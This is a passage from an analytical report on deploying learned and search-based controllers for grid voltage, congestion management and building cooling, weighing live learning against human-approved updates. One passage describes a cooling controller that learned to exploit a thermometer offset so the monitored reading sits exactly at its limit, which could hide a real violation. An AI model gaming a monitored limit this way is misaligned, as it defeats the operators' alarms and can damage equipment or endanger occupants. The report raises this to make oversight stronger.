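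This suggests that fixed policies can tolerate some changes without retraining. However, the 5,000 scenarios covered only ten different outages. If those ten were a random sample, the agent could still fail on up to 26% of new outages. Shi and colleagues conclude that such agents are suitable for real grids, but simulated tests of these particular errors are not enough to support that conclusion.

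The reward also affected equipment wear. One agent averaged about 16 tap changes (adjustments to a transformer's voltage ratio) per test case. With a reward for leaving equipment alone, the average fell to about 11. An operator watching only the voltages might not notice the difference.

Some designs go further towards live learning. *Power Grid Reactive Voltage Control Method Based on Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a US patent, includes a "continuous online learning module" in a regional control centre, but a patent is not evidence that the design works safely.

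An operator could hardly approve a voltage action every five minutes for a whole shift, so it makes more sense for the controller to act within strict limits while the operator watches and can veto unusual actions. The controller's policy should stay fixed between approved batch updates.

The choice depends mostly on how often a fixed policy fails after the grid changes. A yearly update may be enough if the policy still works after most new outages and line additions. If every new line makes it unreliable, the company needs either much faster releases or a conventional controller.

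### Congestion management with an operator

Congestion management leaves people time to approve each action, at least when they plan ahead. Their approval matters because splitting the wrong substation can start a cascading failure. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that planners at a German grid operator take about 45 minutes to find switching actions manually, and those at a Belgian operator aim for less than 30. They have to finish before the main redispatch planning starts, because switching is free, while redispatch costs money. Congestion management cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024.

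Westerbeck and colleagues developed software that recommends switching actions within 15 minutes. This leaves planners about 30 minutes for review in Germany and up to 15 in Belgium. As of May 2026, planners at both companies were testing the software.

The software searches for grid layouts instead of using a learned policy. It makes random changes to possible layouts, keeps the promising ones and changes them again. A simplified calculation tests tens of thousands of layouts per second, so at 20,000 per second a ten-minute search covers 12 million. A full power-flow calculation then checks the best candidates, and planners receive a range of options that trade congestion relief against the amount of switching. Each search starts from the current grid model, so a new power line requires an updated model but no retraining.

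Planners have to check an option before they approve it. The software checks for overloads after the loss of individual elements, but it leaves out short-circuit currents and dynamic stability because calculating them takes too long. Westerbeck and colleagues rely on operators to study both where necessary.

Other tools close to control rooms also use search instead of learning. TenneT's GridOptions, described in *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues), uses optimization to recommend switching actions up to a day ahead. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms that plan a whole day at once, using criteria that reflect real operators' decisions, including the worst line loading after a failure and the number of switching actions.

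Learned controllers are further from use. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) suggests switching and redispatch on a simulated grid, and operators can adjust how strongly it favors one over the other. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a German project that uses reinforcement learning to select grid layouts. The project's last stage is a test on real grids, and a control-room recommender is a future aim. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, lists two current uses of machine learning, neither of which is for control.

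NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, found that 13 transmission companies in Europe, Asia and the United States had partly developed, operational tools for optimizing network layouts. In most cases, support staff run the simulations and advise the operators. NESO estimates that full automation would take several years and cost £50–100 million.

Human planners also do this better than one might expect. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* calculated that ideal switching could reduce its combined measure of congestion costs by 50.7%, and that current German practice already achieves about 70% of this reduction. Human planning therefore lowers the measure from 100 to about 65, and ideal switching could lower it to 49. The remaining improvement is worth having, but it doesn't justify a much higher risk of blackouts.

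Live learning is hard to justify here because there are so few examples to learn from. With one planning round a day, planners who changed a tenth of the recommendations would produce about 36 corrections a year. An engineer could check all of them in a few days, so an approved update every few months would lose almost nothing compared with immediate learning. Mussi and colleagues propose an assistant that learns continuously from operators' feedback. Here it would learn only slightly faster, and from corrections that no engineer had checked.

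The best arrangement is therefore a search tool or an offline-trained recommender, with human approval of every action and every update. When a problem leaves too little time for a new search, companies can use layouts prepared in advance. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) selects a small set of layouts for different combinations of wind and demand, to avoid the risks of real-time switching decisions.

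This choice depends on planners reviewing the options. If records show that planners accept most options within seconds, the tool is in effect an automatic controller and needs to be tested as strictly as one before release.

### Cooling of large buildings and data centres

Cooling provides the best evidence for learning in operation. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with the building-management company Trane Technologies to test a controller from Google and DeepMind on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller chose temperatures, water flows and which equipment to run.

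In each three-month test, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller alternated, usually a day at a time. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Both controllers broke the comfort and equipment limits at times, but the learned controller kept to them about as well as the rule-based one.

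Ten neural networks, updated every day using all the data collected so far, predicted energy use and possible violations. At each step, the controller considered up to 100,000 actions and removed those likely to break a limit. From the rest, it usually chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of steps, or about 14 times on each day in control, it instead tried a promising action whose predicted outcome was uncertain.

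This agent's arrangement is continual learning, because its stored data grow every day and include the controller's own experiments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the agent as trained offline, which is true of its method, since it learns from stored data.

People decided when the learned controller could act, but nobody approved its individual actions. Trane's rules ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after a building operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if a violation exceeded the tolerance or the controller found no permitted action. Either company could also turn the learned controller off, and a person then had to flip the switch again. The researchers used a set of tests as the main criterion for deploying a new model, but they don't state whether every daily update had to pass them.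 The arrangement therefore falls somewhere between live learning and approved batch updates.

The tests revealed a serious fault in the networks trained on records from Trane's rules. The rules had almost always produced the same actions, so the networks learned to ignore the actions and predict from the weather and cooling demand alone. The researchers partly fixed this by giving the networks fewer, better-chosen inputs and by training only on the learned controller's own data, although they had about ten times as much data from the rules. They had no accurate simulator, so some experiments on the real plant were hard to avoid.

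Even so, the trial doesn't establish that daily learning caused the savings. Savings grew over time, but Luo and colleagues give better models, software fixes and autumn weather as possible reasons. They compared the learned controller with fixed rules but not with a frozen copy of itself. Controllers can also be trained before they are deployed. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes agents that were trained in a digital twin and then took control of heating and cooling in a 15,000-square-metre building in northern Europe in 2020.

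One of the controller's improvements also shows a risk of continual learning. The chillers' thermometers read 2°F higher than the one in the main water pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47°F, so that the main thermometer read exactly 45°F. This saves energy if the chillers' thermometers are wrong, but if the main thermometer is wrong, the controller has learned to exceed the limit without setting off an alarm.

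Google's data centres are a less certain example. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* describes their controller as reinforcement learning that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't accept it as a confirmed case without a public primary source, because it may have used predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of them from Google and DeepMind, call their own core algorithm "similar" to the data-centre one. None of the three sources establishes when the data-centre controller's parameters changed, which matters more here than whether it counts as reinforcement learning. The 2026 economics survey also regards the two commercial sites as field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

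The time available depends on how quickly a room heats up. Suppose an office receives 200 kilowatts of heat and needs 400 megajoules to warm by 1°C. Without cooling, it warms by 1.8°C an hour, so a 3°C margin lasts 100 minutes. If a server hall produces 1 megawatt and needs only 100 megajoules per degree, it warms by 0.6°C a minute, and a 10°C margin lasts less than 17 minutes.

For an ordinary building, frequent updates and limited experiments are reasonable if automatic tests screen every new version and the rule-based controller stays ready to take over. Where the thermal margin is small, as in a densely packed server hall or a building where patients depend on the cooling, engineers should not run live experiments and should approve each version individually.

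### The four choices

The windows and arrangements below are starting points, and each operator would have to replace them with figures for its own equipment.

| Controller | Decision window | Worst plausible harm | Human role | Arrangement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast frequency support from inverters | About a second | Blackout, if a whole fleet responds wrongly | Approve settings and updates, review events afterwards | Offline training, then approved batch updates in stages | Inertia that varies too much for one policy: switch between approved policies |
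| Regional voltage control | Minutes, up to 30 | Damaged equipment or regional blackout | Watch and veto, approve updates | Offline training, then approved batch updates | Frequent failures after grid changes: faster releases or a conventional controller |
| Congestion management | 15 to 30 minutes for review in day-ahead planning, less in real time | Cascading blackout | Approve every action and every update | Search tool, or offline-trained recommender with approved batch updates | Approval out of habit: test it as an automatic controller |
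| Cooling of buildings and data centres | About 17 to 100 minutes in the examples | Discomfort and wasted energy, or overheated servers | Switch it on and off, set limits, review test results | Frequent tested updates with limited live experiments | A small thermal margin: no live experiments, and approval of each version |
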